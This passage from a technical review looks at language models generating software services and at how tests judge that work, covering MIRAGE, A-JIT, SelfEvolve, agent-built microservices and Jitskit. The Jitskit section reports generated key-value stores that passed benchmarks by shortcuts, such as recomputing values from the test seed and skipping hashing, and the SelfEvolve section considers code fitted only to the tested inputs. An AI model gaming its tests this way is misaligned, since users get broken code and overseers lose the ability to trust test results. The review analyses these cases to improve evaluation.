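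Under Zhang's looser, structural measure, a scenario passes if every status code matches and every reply has the same fields, types and nesting as the real one. The strict measure also requires the values that the caller sees, such as an error message or a converted price, to be right. A set of rules decides most cases and allows for values that legitimately differ between runs, such as timestamps and generated identifiers. When the rules cannot decide, Claude Opus and GPT-5.5 judge the pair of replies, and a person settles any disagreement. Only GPT-5.5 is independent of the tested model's developer, since Opus and Sonnet are both Anthropic models, although Zhang describes both judges as coming from outside the tested model's family. This has little effect on the result, because 277 of the 304 runs that passed with source code did so on the rules alone.

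| Method | Evidence available | Structure matches | Values match too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record-replay | recorded traffic | 11% | 0% |
| Pattern mining | recorded traffic | 13% | 1% |
| Splicing recorded replies | recorded traffic with full replies | 37% | 7% |
| MIRAGE | caller's code, traffic summary | 33% | 18% |
| MIRAGE | the same, plus an example reply | 77% | 40% |
| MIRAGE | caller's code, traffic summary, dependency's source | 99% | 93% |

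Sock Shop's payment service, the one with the $100 limit, shows where the gap comes from. Record-replay and pattern mining, which extracts rules from recorded traffic, both wrongly approve the charge of $100.01. Claude has the source code, including the limit, in its prompt, so it refuses the charge as the real service does.

The older methods scored 0 and 1 percent, but they would do better on everyday traffic. Zhang chose scenarios that the recordings did not cover, and the recordings for the two public shops contained only addresses and status codes, with no reply bodies. The scores therefore measure how the older methods handle unfamiliar cases. That is still the comparison that matters for errors and limits, which a caller rarely encounters but must handle correctly.

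The 93 percent score held up in several variations. On the unpublished system, where memorised code could not help, the strict score was 87 percent, against 95 percent for each public shop. Translating the source of one service from Python into Go and Java left its score unchanged. Zhang also ran one caller's own eight tests against both the real services and MIRAGE, and each test had the same outcome on both. Each reply took 1.5 to 3 seconds, and the full set of scenarios cost 16 to 82 cents per dependency. That delay and cost are tolerable in a test run but would be hard to accept in a busy live system.

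Zhang's results appear to conflict with those of Liu and colleagues, whose models also had source code but got the stored data right in at most a quarter of cases. However, Liu and colleagues compared all the stored data after each call, including exact times, whereas Zhang compared only what the caller could see. Zhang's scenarios also average 1.7 requests, so a hidden error has little chance to affect a later reply. All 18 scenarios about multi-step processes, such as reserving and then confirming, passed with source code, but a test of a few requests cannot show whether the same model would keep its records accurate over a day of traffic.

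### Information mattered more than the model

Without the dependency's source code, MIRAGE failed the strict measure in 90 of the 110 scenarios. Zhang gave these 90 to two stronger models, Claude Opus and GPT-5.5, which solved 11 between them.

Zhang then went back to Claude Sonnet and added one example reply for each type of request, with the changeable values removed. The structural score rose from 33 to 77 percent, and 56 of the 79 scenarios that neither stronger model had solved now had the right structure. An example reply mostly shows the fields' names and nesting, which no model can predict reliably, and shows much less about the rules behind the values. The strict score rose only from 18 to 40 percent.

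The effect also varied with how much of a service's behaviour can be inferred from the code that calls it. Without the service's source code, MIRAGE passed every scenario for the shopping cart in Online Boutique, because the calling code shows nearly everything a cart does. It passed 9 percent of the scenarios for user accounts in Sock Shop, where the correct replies depend on accounts already stored in the service.

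The source code alone was also insufficient, giving a structural score of 97 percent but a strict score of only 75 percent. Adding the caller's code and the traffic summary raised the strict score to 92 percent in the same run. A system that replaces an offline service should therefore give the model the callers' code too, even when the original source is available.

A service that nobody has built has no source code to read, so the 93 percent does not apply to it. It also has no recorded traffic or example replies. When MIRAGE had only the caller's code, it scored 16 percent on the strict measure, and a new service may not even have a caller yet. Zhang measured agreement with an original service, and here there is none, so the 16 percent does not estimate how often a newly invented service would be wrong. It does show how little of an existing contract a model can reconstruct from the caller's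 code alone.

Even for an offline service, the best result applies to a somewhat unusual case, because an operator who has the source code can often just restart the original. A generated replacement is more useful when the original belongs to another company or depends on a database that is down, but operators usually can't get another company's source code.

Zhang tested generated replies, and the percentages might differ for generated code. But missing information would affect both, because a model that has never seen the $100 limit cannot include it in a reply or a program.

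### A-JIT: values first, then code

Marron and Barr combine the two approaches in *A-JIT*, their September 2026 successor to prorogued programming. A programmer who has not yet written a function marks the gap with a *typed hole*, and the program runs with the hole in it. The hole specifies the input and output types, and it can include a description, formal conditions on the result, and links to examples.

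When the program reaches the hole, the system proceeds as follows:

1. It looks for a stored example with the same input and, if it finds one, reuses the output.
2. Otherwise, a model generates an output for this one input, and a checker rejects any value that breaks the declared types or conditions. If several values seem plausible, the system can ask the user or try out more than one.
3. It stores the input and output as a pair.
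4. Once it has enough pairs, a model writes the whole function from the pairs and the conditions, and the function takes over.

The model generates the replies to early callers, and code produces the replies to later ones. The system keeps the stored pairs, so it can generate the function again if the requirements change.

In Marron and Barr's weather conversion, the input is a temperature range of 58 to 80 degrees Fahrenheit with no rain. To convert to Celsius, the function subtracts 32 and multiplies by 5/9, which gives 14 and 27 after rounding. The type for a temperature range carries a rule that the low value must not exceed the high one. Here is how that rule treats the correct result and two wrong ones:

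| Result | Low | High | Passes the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 14 °C | 27 °C | yes |
| Low and high swapped | 27 °C | 14 °C | no |
| 32 not subtracted | 32 °C | 44 °C | yes |

Marron and Barr show that the rule catches the swapped fields. It cannot catch the missing subtraction, because multiplying both numbers by 5/9 keeps them in the same order. The faulty conversion can therefore turn a mild day into a dangerous heatwave while still meeting every declared condition. One example from a reliable source would expose the error. Water freezes at 32 °F, which should convert to 0 °C, but the faulty conversion gives about 18 °C.

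In their version, the program already contains a tested function for converting temperatures, and the generated code calls it, which removes the risk for this step. If no such function exists and the model makes the mistake while generating single values, the error passes into the code. The pairs 58 to 32 and 80 to 44 fit the faulty formula, so a function written from them will reproduce it, and checking the function against the same pairs won't reveal the error.

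Even if all the pairs are correct, they may not cover every case. Suppose the system collects them all during a dry week. Each pair has zero rain in its input and no rainfall value in its output, because the developer asked for zero rainfall to be left out. A function that always leaves out the rainfall fits every pair and also satisfies the developer's condition, which only covers forecasts with zero rain. The error appears with the first storm, after the code has replaced the model. Marron and Barr suggest trying generated functions on new requests before relying on them, which would help if the trial lasted long enough to include rain.

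The design has not been evaluated, so nobody knows how many pairs are enough or how often the generated values would be wrong. *Program Synthesis via Test-Time Transduction* (2025) offers some evidence for a related idea, in which a model predicts the outputs for the actual test inputs and the system uses those predictions to make its generated programs more robust. Accuracy rose by up to 196 percent across four datasets. This suggests that a model's answers for individual inputs can lead to better code, at least when those inputs include the unusual cases the code must handle.

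## Testing correctness by removing a real service and having it rewritten

Nobody has measured how often A-JIT or the Hyderabad guide produces correct code. A *remove-and-regenerate test* can measure this for software that already works. A researcher deletes one component of a project, has a model write it again, and runs the project's tests on the result. In the Hyderabad guide, this would mean deleting the human-written crowd monitor and checking whether the model's replacement returns the right density.

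This method closely resembles replacing a service that has gone offline. The callers still exist, the tests predate the model's code, and the researcher can confirm that the original service passes them. The resemblance is weaker for a service that nobody has built. Even for an offline service, it depends heavily on how the researcher describes the missing component to the model, because a description written with the original code at hand can contain details that a live system would not have.

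### Serverless functions and the empty stub

Arun, Tedla and Vaidhyanathan (2025), in *LLMs for Generation of Architectural Components*, applied the test to *serverless functions*, short programs that a cloud provider runs in response to an event such as a web request. They picked ten functions from four public projects, preferring those that the existing tests covered best. They deleted one function at a time and asked five models to rewrite it: GPT-4, GPT-3.5-Turbo, a DeepSeek model and two small models with about 7 billion parameters each.

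Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote a description of each missing function from the original code, and every prompt included that description. Each prompt also gave one of three levels of context: the project's README file, a summary of the rest of the code, or that summary plus some of the project's other functions as examples. The models wrote 145 functions in all. Arun and colleagues ran each project's full set of tests and counted the tests for the missing function separately. They then spent an average of 15 minutes per function fixing small errors, such as wrong imports and undefined names, and ran the tests again.

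| Context | All project tests, no fixes | Function's own tests, no fixes | All project tests, after fixes | Function's own tests, after fixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| README | 49% | 1% | 70% | 10% |
| Summary of the code | 66% | 0% | 79% | 34% |
| Summary and examples | 73% | 7% | 85% | 44% |

With the richest context, the projects passed 73 percent of their tests before anyone had corrected the code, but most of those tests don't use the missing function. Suppose a project has 100 tests, and 10 of them use the crowd monitor. An empty stub, which has the right name but does nothing, fails those 10 and passes the other 90, so the project scores 90 percent without a working crowd monitor. A monitor that passes half of its 10 tests raises the score only to 95 percent. In general, if a project has N tests, k of them use the function, and the new version passes p of those, the score is (N − k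 + p) / N. The score cannot fall below (N − k) / N unless the new code breaks something else.

This minimum appears in the results for a project called laconia. Before any fixes, all five models scored exactly 74.36 percent with all three kinds of prompt, and none passed any of the function's own tests. One of the small models, Artigenz-Coder, did write stubs. Its code for another project, StackJanitor, contained little more than comments with instructions to assume that the necessary functions existed.

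Some scores fell below the minimum. In the TagBot project, three models scored zero when they had only the README, while the other two scored 83 percent. The zeros probably occurred because a file that fails to load can prevent every test from running. The project-wide score is therefore useful for checking whether the new code breaks other parts of the project.

More context seems to have helped mainly in this respect, since the pass rate on the function's own tests rose only from 1 to 7 percent, and all of the 7 percent came from one project, codebox-npm. Even the rise from 49 to 73 percent is somewhat exaggerated, because the results for the richest context leave out TagBot, and GPT-4's averages for the other two levels are lower than its scores on the individual projects imply. Recalculated for the three projects that appear at every level, the averages are 60, 65 and 73 percent.

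The fixes raised the share of their own tests that DeepSeek's functions passed from 13 percent to 71 percent with the richest context. In one case, a helper function returned only a tag's value instead of the whole tag, as the original did, and correcting the return statement improved the result. A system that puts code into service immediately has nobody to make such fixes, so the 7 percent is the relevant figure for these models.

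Researchers can avoid the misleading minimum score by first running the tests on a stub and discarding any that pass. *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can rebuild entire programs from their documentation and a compiled copy that the models can run but not read. Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted* explains that each of the benchmark's tests had to pass on the original program and fail on a dummy. Under that rule, all 15 laconia scores of 74.36 percent would have been zero.

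### Whole services written by agents

Adnan, who also led the Hyderabad study, later applied the test to larger components in *Can AI Agents Generate Microservices?* (Adnan, Esposito and colleagues, 2026). The components were microservices, which a team can build and deploy separately but which work together as one application. The researchers used three *agents*, programs that let a model read files, run commands, see the errors and revise its work. These were Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4, Codex with GPT-5, and Code Qwen with Qwen3-Coder, all 2025 models.

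The agents rewrote three services in each of four projects. PiggyMetrics, which manages personal finances, and Train-Ticket, a booking system with 41 services, are public and popular. The other two, TeamSync and Project Management, are unpublished student projects.

In half of the runs, the agents worked inside the existing system: Adnan and colleagues deleted the service's folder but left everything else, including the callers and the service's unit tests, which the agents could read. In the other half, the researchers also deleted the service's configuration and the other services' calls to it, and the agents worked from requirements alone. Each agent tried every service once with a short prompt and once with a prompt that added a summary Claude Code had written from the original service's code. The study produced 144 services.

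| Agent | Inside the system, short prompt | Inside the system, with summary | Requirements alone, short prompt | Requirements alone, with summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 75.9% | 50.3% | 98.1% | 81.4% |
| Claude Code | 73.7% | 63.2% | 96.9% | 97.8% |
| Code Qwen | 50.5% | 47.2% | 81.9% | 89.5% |

The agents scored higher when they worked from requirements alone than when they worked inside the surrounding system, but this may not mean that knowing less helped them, because the two sets of scores come from different tests. The scores inside the system come from the missing service's own unit tests, and the scores from requirements alone come from the tests of other services that use it.

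Unit tests often depend on how a programmer organised the original code. In Train-Ticket, the tests for the payment service refer to a class called Money and a storage component called AddMoneyRepository. Codex, working from requirements, called them MoneyTransaction and MoneyTransactionRepository. The tests failed to compile, although Adnan and colleagues judged that the payment functions were correct. Callers never see these names, so they are not part of the service contract. An agent inside the existing system could read the tests, copy the names and see some of the expected answers, which would make the tests easier to pass.

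The tests of other services don't depend on class names, but they detect a fault only if it affects something they check. Even a poor service may also score high on them, as on the project-wide tests in the serverless study. Every agent scored 100 percent on TeamSync with both prompts. On Train-Ticket, five of the six combinations of agent and prompt scored exactly 97.0 percent, while the original system scored 81.5 percent. Three different agents are unlikely to have written equally good services that were all better than the original, so the identical scores probably reflect the tests rather than the quality of the services.

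These tests can at least detect a missing service. With the short prompt, Code Qwen stopped without writing any code in three runs, and its score on Train-Ticket was only 33.3 percent. But the rates of 81 to 98 percent are weak evidence that the services were correct, because Adnan and colleagues do not report how many of the tests depend on the generated service, or whether they restored the other services' calls to it before testing.

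In the study by Adnan and colleagues, services written by agents passed an average of 65 percent of their tests when written inside an existing system and 95 percent when written from requirements alone. The paper concludes that agents produce functionally correct services in 65 and 95 percent of cases. The scores do not support this, because the average can be 95 percent even if every service fails some of its tests.

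### When a longer prompt makes the result worse

Adding a summary lowered the average score of all three agents when they worked inside the existing system. The clearest example is the notification service in PiggyMetrics. With the short prompt, Codex explored the project, found that the database needed special converters for one type of data, and passed every test. The summary mentioned the converters only briefly and gave more space to login and scheduled tasks. With the summary, Codex left the converters out, and 12 of the 18 tests failed.

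Zhang's results for MIRAGE suggest the opposite, since each addition to the prompt improved the replies. But the model in MIRAGE could see only its prompt, while these agents could open any file in the project. A summary may have led them to read less of the code, and they did process less input when they had one. The case for short prompts is still uncertain, because the difference between the prompts across the whole study was not statistically significant (p = 0.14). Chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about one time in seven.

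Inside the existing system and with the short prompt, Claude Code and Codex together averaged 94 percent on the two public projects and 55 percent on the two private student projects. Adnan and colleagues suspect that the models had seen the public code in training. With only two projects of each kind, differences in the quality of the code or its documentation could also explain the gap. An operator whose code is private should still expect a figure closer to 55 percent from models of that generation.

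Code Qwen took an average of 7.6 minutes to write a service, Claude Code took 7.8 and Codex took 16.6, though the paper's abstract gives the range as 6 to 16 minutes. One Codex run took 104 minutes. The average cost ranged from $2.98 with Code Qwen to $13.28 with Claude Code. Generating a replacement of this size is therefore useful only in a long outage.

### More complex specifications

Tests that communicate with a service only through its interface avoid the problem of class names. *LLM Agents for Generating Microservice-based Applications* (Yellin, 2025) uses such tests on two applications that Yellin wrote himself, so that no model could have seen them in training. One manages a public library and the other a restaurant's dishes and their nutritional values, and each has four services. Yellin ran one generated service at a time with three human-written ones, as a replacement would run.

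He also proposed a measure of a specification's complexity. The measure counts the words, the other services that each service calls, the software packages it needs, and the single values and collections in its data. A language model adds a difficulty rating from 1 to 5. The last row of the table gives the average share of tests that first drafts by OpenAI's o3-mini passed.

| | Library | Restaurant |
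|---|---|---|
| Words in the specification | 1,399 | 1,905 |
| Calls to other services | 3 | 6 |
| Packages per service | 4 | 4 |
| Single values and collections | 22 and 4 | 25 and 5 |
| Difficulty rating | 3 | 4 |
| Tests passed, by service | 84–94% | 11–24%, authentication 66% |

Scores fell much more steeply from the library to the restaurant than the length of the specification would suggest. The restaurant made twice as many calls to other services and also had to check who was allowed to do what. Yellin compares only two applications, so his results cannot show which of these features matters most. The scores leave out code that failed to start. For example, 13 of the 15 drafts of the library's cardholder service started, and those passed 94 percent of their tests on average. Counting the other two as zero lowers the average to 82 percent.

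One error can make several tests fail, so a low score does not necessarily mean that the code contains many errors. The restaurant's dish service had to save each new dish in a database and return it to the caller. The database automatically adds an identifier in a format that the standard JSON conversion cannot handle. The generated code often did not deal with this format and crashed whenever someone added a dish. Later tests also failed because there was no dish to read, change or delete.

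Yellin tested this explanation by having o3-mini write the code for one type of request at a time and inserting it into the human-written service. First drafts passed 78.5 percent of the relevant tests for reading dishes, 91.7 percent for deleting them, and only 23.8 percent for adding them. The smaller tasks came with some extra help, such as the names of available packages, so their size alone may not explain the better results. One crash in the code that adds dishes can still make the whole service useless to a caller.

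Other errors came from wrong assumptions about a service that the new code had to call. An outside nutrition service returned the text "Only available for premium subscribers" instead of an amount of protein. The model's code failed when it tried to read this text as a number, although the application didn't need the figure. Once Yellin described the service's behaviour in the prompt, the code handled it correctly, but the test results hardly changed because other errors remained.

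### Repair from logs and from failed tests

A system with no engineer available can let the model correct its own code. Yellin gave o3-mini the error messages and failed tests from each unsuccessful draft and asked for one revision. This raised the average for the restaurant's authentication service from 66 to 79 percent and for its ratings service from 11 to 39 percent, but the dish service improved by only two percentage points.

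In the library application, the revisions often made services worse. Five of the revised cardholder services started, but none passed any tests. Yellin traces such complete failures to faults like stray text in the code, which caused errors throughout the service. A system that repairs its own services should therefore keep the earlier version unless the revision passes more tests.

A newly generated service may have no prepared tests, but it produces logs when it runs. *LLM-Generated Microservice Implementations from RESTful API Definitions* (Chauhan, Rasheed and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that uses these logs for repair. GPT-4 writes a service in JavaScript from an OpenAPI description and starts it in an isolated software environment. If something goes wrong, the user can ask the tool to fetch the logs and look for the cause. The model then rewrites the faulty code and restarts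 the service, and the user decides whether it now works.

Chauhan and colleagues evaluated the tool by asking six practitioners to try it and fill in a survey. The practitioners rated the match between code and specification 7 out of 10 on average. Four of them had no experience with microservices, and the study gives no test pass rates, so it is unclear how often the repairs worked. Chauhan and colleagues acknowledge that some suggested fixes were insufficient and that users had to make further changes by hand.

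Logs can reveal only some of the errors in Yellin's study. The crash in the dish service leaves an error message that a model can use. But some generated services answered requests without a valid login with status code 400 (bad request), when the specification required 401 (unauthorised). These services ran normally and logged no fault, so only a test that expected 401 exposed the mistake, which o3-mini then corrected.

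### Results with newer models

Several studies from 2026 measured how well newer models build complete services from written requirements. Most of these studies did not begin by removing a service from a working system, as the remove-and-regenerate tests do. Their results are still relevant to replacement services because the studies tested the finished service from outside.

*RepoGenesis* (Peng, Yin and colleagues, January 2026) tested how well coding tools could build microservices from a README file that described the functions, inputs and outputs. GitHub's Copilot, using Claude Sonnet 4.5, did best. About 95 percent of its Python services started, and together they included 70 percent of the required operations. However, Copilot scored only 24 percent on functional correctness. Half of the failures analysed in the paper involved inconsistencies between files.

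Services written by other tools often failed before anyone could test what they did. MetaGPT, also using Claude, included 73 percent of the operations when writing in Python, but only 13 percent of its services started. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a set of 224 tasks in existing back ends (the parts of applications that run on a server), also found configuration and deployment to be persistent obstacles.

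*BackendForge* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, July 2026) gave models unusually complete instructions for 56 back ends. Each model received a written description of the required behaviour and an OpenAPI file defining the message formats. It could write and run its own tests, but it never saw the scoring tests. A service counted as successful only if it passed every scoring test.

Guo and colleagues began with 7,250 tests. They then had a model look for required behaviour that their own reference services, also written by a model, got wrong. A second model rejected any test that the written contract did not support. For instance, if the contract did not specify what should happen when a caller deletes something that doesn't exist, a test could not require an error. The search added 640 tests, or about 11 per service.

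| Model | Fully correct, original tests | Fully correct, with added tests | Cost per service |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 55.4% | 28.6% | $3.39 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 58.9% | 17.9% | $5.55 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 39.3% | 3.6% | $2.76 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 32.1% | 3.6% | $0.09 |

The additional tests made up only 8 percent of the final set, but they cut GPT-5.5's success rate almost in half. Claude Opus 4.7's rate fell even further, which put GPT-5.5 ahead. Nearly a third of the added tests concerned permissions. Another fifth checked whether a service kept its stored data consistent, which only 2.4 percent of the original tests did. The added tests target mistakes that a model had already made, so ordinary callers would meet these errors less often than the scores suggest. Still, more than half of the Claude Opus 4.7 services that had passed every original test violated their written contract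 in at least one way.

In a further experiment, DeepSeek V4 Pro could check whether its current version passed all the hidden tests, but not which ones had failed. This raised the number of fully correct services from two to seven. On one task, the model gave up after nine failed checks and submitted the service anyway. Because a model can stop working on a service before finishing it, a system that generates services needs a rule for handling unfinished ones.

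These back ends average 42 operations each, far more than most services a running system would need at short notice. The crowd monitor, for example, has one. Newer models do much better on limited tasks. Kryukov and Petrov (2026) tested models on 21 tasks in Ruby on Rails, a framework for building web applications. In September, Claude Fable 5.1 succeeded in 58 of 63 runs (92 percent), with a median time of 5.4 minutes. It solved 20 of the 21 tasks at least once.

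*ViBench 2.0* (Catasta, November 2026) provides the best evidence on complete products. It describes a benchmark that the software platform Replit uses to choose its models. Agents build 17 web products from 241 feature requests in total, and a program operates each finished product in a browser, following 544 test plans. The three strongest models passed up to 98 percent of the plans, but at most 65 percent of their products worked completely.

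The difference is mostly arithmetic. Each product has 32 plans on average, and if each plan independently had a 98 percent chance of passing, only 52 percent of products would pass all 32. The actual figure can be higher because failures tend to cluster in the same products.

Catasta also reports that, on the public part of the benchmark, the share of products that fully worked rose from 3 to 53 percent over three releases of one model family. Models are improving so quickly that the pass rates of GPT-4 or Claude Sonnet 4 are no longer useful estimates of what a current model can do. Even for the strongest models, the share of tests passed still overstates the share of services that work completely.

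Rebuilding a program without its source code has also become more feasible. When Yang and colleagues published their benchmark in May, none of nine models had fully rebuilt any program. In June, *MirrorCode* (O'Connell, 2026), a benchmark from the research organisation Epoch AI, reported that AI can reimplement entire programs without seeing the original code. An operator who learns that another company will soon shut down a service is in a similar position, because a model can send requests to the service while it is still running and compare the replies with those of its own version. This is impossible after a sudden outage.

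## What passing tests can and cannot establish

A remove-and-regenerate test can use the tests that came with the project. A new service has no existing tests, so the system has to write them too. Tests written by the same model or pipeline as the code are called *self-written tests*. They catch many errors, but a model that misreads a request can make the same mistake in both the code and the tests, and the faulty code will then pass.

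### SelfEvolve: tests before and after the code

Fahim, Adebayo and Ferrari published *Software Self-Extension with SelfEvolve* in April 2026. ReqEvolve later took over its test loop. SelfEvolve adds functions to a running Python program, and GPT-4.1 does all the writing and judging. In the paper's example, a user asks for the eigenvalues of a matrix, a set of numbers that characterise it, and no registered function computes them. The system then works as follows:

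1. The model turns the request into a function name, compute_eigenvalues, and a one-sentence requirement.
2. From the requirement alone, it writes tests, each with an input and the output it expects. It decides how many to write.
3. It writes the function from the requirement and the tests. The function may call existing ones, in this case one that multiplies matrices.
4. The system runs the tests, and the model reads the results and gives a first verdict. After a failure, the process returns to step 2 with a message such as "expected [2.0, 3.0] but received [1.7, 3.4]".
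5. After a pass, the model reads the finished code and writes further tests, aimed at error handling and unusual inputs.
6. The system runs these with a limit of 30 seconds, and the model gives a second verdict. A failure again leads back to step 2.
7. After a second pass, the system promotes the function. It stores the code and a description, reloads the module without restarting the program, and calls the function with the user's matrix.

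The model writes new tests on each of its six attempts, so a correct test that the code failed can change or disappear on the next attempt.

Fahim, Adebayo and Ferrari set 11 problems and ran each five times. They scored the results with a separate set of handwritten tests, which they never gave to SelfEvolve. They also ran a version that skipped the first verdict and went straight from the code to the final check.

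| Type of problem | Runs | Passed, full loop | Passed, no test-first stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working with existing code of 577 to 783 lines | 20 | 18 | 13 |
| Building on earlier functions | 15 | 14 | 11 |
| Processing a data file | 20 | 19 | 16 |
| All | 55 | 51 (92.7%) | 40 (72.7%) |

The full loop also needed fewer attempts, 2.2 on average instead of 4.7, so writing tests first helped even though the same model wrote both the tests and the code.

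The best of three existing coding frameworks, AutoGen, passed 17 of the 55 runs, or 30.9 percent. The paper gives SelfEvolve's lead as 61.8 percent, but this is the difference in percentage points, and SelfEvolve succeeded three times as often. SelfEvolve still passed 40 runs without its test-first stage, so that stage accounts for less than half of the lead. AutoGen passed none of the 20 runs that involved existing code, and it only partially supports analysing a code base, so access to the surrounding code probably explains much of the gap.

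The hand-written tests are independent of GPT-4.1, but some are loose. One requires only that an average rating lie between 3.0 and 5.0, so a function that returned 3.4 instead of 4.1 would pass. Fahim, Adebayo and Ferrari also reviewed the generated code by hand to make up for gaps in the tests.

The four failed runs came from four different problems, and SelfEvolve solved each of those problems in the other four runs. The same request can therefore produce a correct function in one run and a wrong one in another. Fahim, Adebayo and Ferrari do not report whether the four functions had passed the self-written tests. If they hadn't, the system ran out of attempts and the user got no answer. If they had, the system permanently registered four wrong functions. The second outcome is much worse for an operator, and the 92.7 percent figure does not distinguish between them.

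The paper names several limits. One model writes both the code and the tests. The evaluation included no *regression testing*, which checks whether a new function breaks existing ones, and the problems were deliberately independent, so such damage was very unlikely to appear. The evaluation also did not cover security or speed. The system is meant for consumer software, not for anything safety-critical.

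### Errors that the code and the tests share

Take the faulty crowd monitor that picks the oldest reading instead of the newest, and so returns 0.3 people per square metre where the right answer is 2.4. Here are two tests a model might write for a request at 5 p.m.:

```python
# written from the request
assert crowd_monitor("Charminar", "17:00") == 2.4

# written from the faulty code
assert crowd_monitor("Charminar", "17:00") == 0.3
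```

The first test rejects the faulty code, but the second accepts it because the model worked out the expected value by following that code. A careful model might notice that the code looks for the wrong reading, and SelfEvolve shows it the requirement again at this stage. But tests derived from the code are better at finding crashes, such as when a square has no readings, than at finding wrong answers.

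A test written from the request catches this error because it is a slip, and the model is unlikely to make the same slip in both the test and the code. A misunderstanding of the request can affect both. Suppose the tourist's guide needs people per square metre, but the request says only "density" and the model takes this to mean a percentage of safe capacity. If the square is 60 percent full, the model writes a test that expects 60 and then code that returns 60, so both rounds of tests pass. A guide that warns tourists above a density of 4 will then turn everyone away from a square that is comfortably busy.

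SelfEvolve uses separate prompts and a fresh call to the model for each role. This prevents the test writer from repeating a mistake from an earlier conversation. But if the request is ambiguous, the same model will still tend to interpret it the same way each time. Fahim, Adebayo and Ferrari plan to use several models, which should help with tendencies peculiar to one model, but less with requests that most readers would misread.

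The third step of the loop creates another weakness because the model can see the tests when it writes the code. It could write a function that returns the expected values for the tested inputs and nonsense for all others. The paper reports no such case. Withholding some of the tests from the model that writes the code would make it harder for such a function to pass.

### How many wrong services pass

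A calculation with invented numbers shows how much depends on the quality of the tests. Suppose a model writes 100 candidate services, 20 of them are wrong, and all 80 correct ones pass their tests.

| | Tests catch 90% of wrong services | Tests catch 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Correct services accepted | 80 | 80 |
| Wrong services accepted | 2 | 10 |
| Share of accepted services that are wrong | 2.4% | 11% |

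If a share q of the candidates is wrong and the tests catch a share c of those, the share of accepted services that are wrong is q(1 − c) / (1 − qc).

When the tests share a service's misunderstandings, the better column can easily become the worse one. If 10 of the 20 wrong services contain slips and the other 10 rest on a misreading that the tests repeat, the tests still catch 90 percent of the slips but none of the misreadings. They then accept 11 wrong services, which make up 12 percent of all accepted services.

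If the system replaces each rejected candidate with a new one that has the same chances, the share in the first column stays at 2.4 percent however many attempts it allows. Repair after a failed test can help or hurt, because the model may find the real cause or may change only what the test checks. The assumption that correct code always passes also fails when a self-written test is wrong. The system then rejects correct code and has the model change it until it matches the wrong expectation.

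The errors add up when new services call earlier ones, as SelfEvolve's functions can. This table gives the chance that at least one service in a chain is wrong, assuming that the errors are independent:

| Services in the chain | Tests catch 90% | Tests catch 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.4% | 11% |
| 5 | 12% | 45% |
| 10 | 22% | 69% |

Not every fault in a chain reaches the final answer, so these figures are somewhat too high, but a fault in a widely used service affects all its callers. Suppose a route planner steers tourists away from crowds and calls the monitor that picks the oldest reading. If the planner's tests replace the monitor with a stand-in that always returns 2.4, they pass, but in use the planner sends tourists into the crowd. If the tests call the real monitor, they may fail, and the model may make the planner correct for the low readings instead of fixing the monitor. Fixing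 the monitor later will then break the planner, and without regression tests nobody will notice.

### Jitskit: what a specification leaves out

A loop that rewrites code until it passes the tests also searches, in effect, for gaps in those tests. *The Time is Here for Just-in-Time Systems* (Liu, Krentsel and colleagues, 2026) documents many such gaps, found while building Jitskit, a system that writes *key-value stores*, which are simple databases that save a value under a key and return it on request. Jitskit is a favourable case for checking by tests because it writes each store before deployment, when no caller is waiting, and so has hours for testing where a city guide would have seconds.

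Correctness is also unusually easy to state. Reading a key must return the last value that someone wrote under it. The rest of the specification comes on three cards:

| Card | What it describes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | The machine and its limits | 64 virtual processors, fast solid-state disks, a memory budget of 8 GB |
| Requirement | What the store must do | Read, write, modify and delete; never return a half-written value |
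| Workload | The expected traffic | 250 million keys, values of 100 bytes, half reads and half writes, some keys far more popular than others |

Four agents work from the cards. The *planner* proposes a design, and the *coder* turns it into a complete program. The system then tests the program for correctness and, if it passes, measures its speed and details such as memory use and waiting times. The *critic* reads the code and the measurements and suggests changes for the next round. Every few rounds, the *auditor* compares the code with the specification, looks for shortcuts that satisfy the tests but defeat their purpose, and writes new tests that block them.

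The fixed tests are far more thorough than any test a model writes for a single request. Five of them simulate crashes and check what the store recovers. Another checks that all 250 million keys are present after loading. In the longest run, the tests covered 1.07 billion reads of earlier writes.

In May 2026, Liu and colleagues reported results for 18 specifications, with Claude Opus 4.7 running 50 rounds on each. All 18 stores passed their tests and were faster than the best of the established systems compared, including Redis and RocksDB. On recorded traffic from Twitter, Jitskit's store was 7 percent faster than FASTER, a store developed by Microsoft. On the most favourable specification, it was 4.6 times as fast as its best rival. A run took less than 12 hours, and the median cost was $63. When the same model worked without the planner, critic and auditor, its stores were either slower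 than Jitskit's or cheated.

### Three failures and their fixes

One early store became about six times faster after a dozen rounds without progress. A human reviewer, surprised by the jump, found a random-number generator in the code for reading. The benchmark computed each test value from the key and a short starting number, or seed. The store kept only 16 bytes per key and recomputed the full value on each read. Every reply was correct, but the store would have failed with real data that a program can't compute from the key, such as a user's address.

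Liu and colleagues fixed this by adding hidden random data to the values in each run, so that the store could no longer derive them. They also recommend tests that restart the store or put it under memory pressure. The same remedy applies to much smaller services. If every square in the crowd monitor's tests measures 400 square metres, code that always divides by 400 will pass but give wrong results for squares of any other size. Varying the area in the tests exposes the error.

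In the second failure, a store ran 17 percent faster on recorded traffic from Meta because it skipped hashing. Most stores use a *hash function* to scramble each key into a position in a table, which spreads all kinds of keys evenly. This one used the last few binary digits of the key as the position. In a table of eight places, keys 0 to 7 each get their own place, but keys 3 and 11 both land in place 3. The keys in the recording were whole numbers without gaps, so no two shared a place. With names or widely scattered numbers as keys, the store would have silently returned wrong values.

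The auditor fixed this by rearranging the keys at random in each run, using a seed the coder could not see. The next version used a real hash function and lost the 17 percent. But the shortcut is a fault only if the real keys may differ from the test keys. Liu and colleagues advise operators who know that the keys will always be consecutive numbers to state this on the workload card, which makes the same code a legitimate optimisation.

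The third failure came from an unstated assumption rather than a shortcut. A card specified a memory budget of 8 GB, and the first workable store used 8.0 GB before it received any requests. It ran out of memory within 30 seconds. The person who wrote the card had assumed that any sensible design would leave room for buffers and the operating system. Once the card had a field for this reserve, the same model left about 15 percent free. But a person had to notice the omission and add the field, and nobody is there to do that when a system writes a service for a waiting caller.

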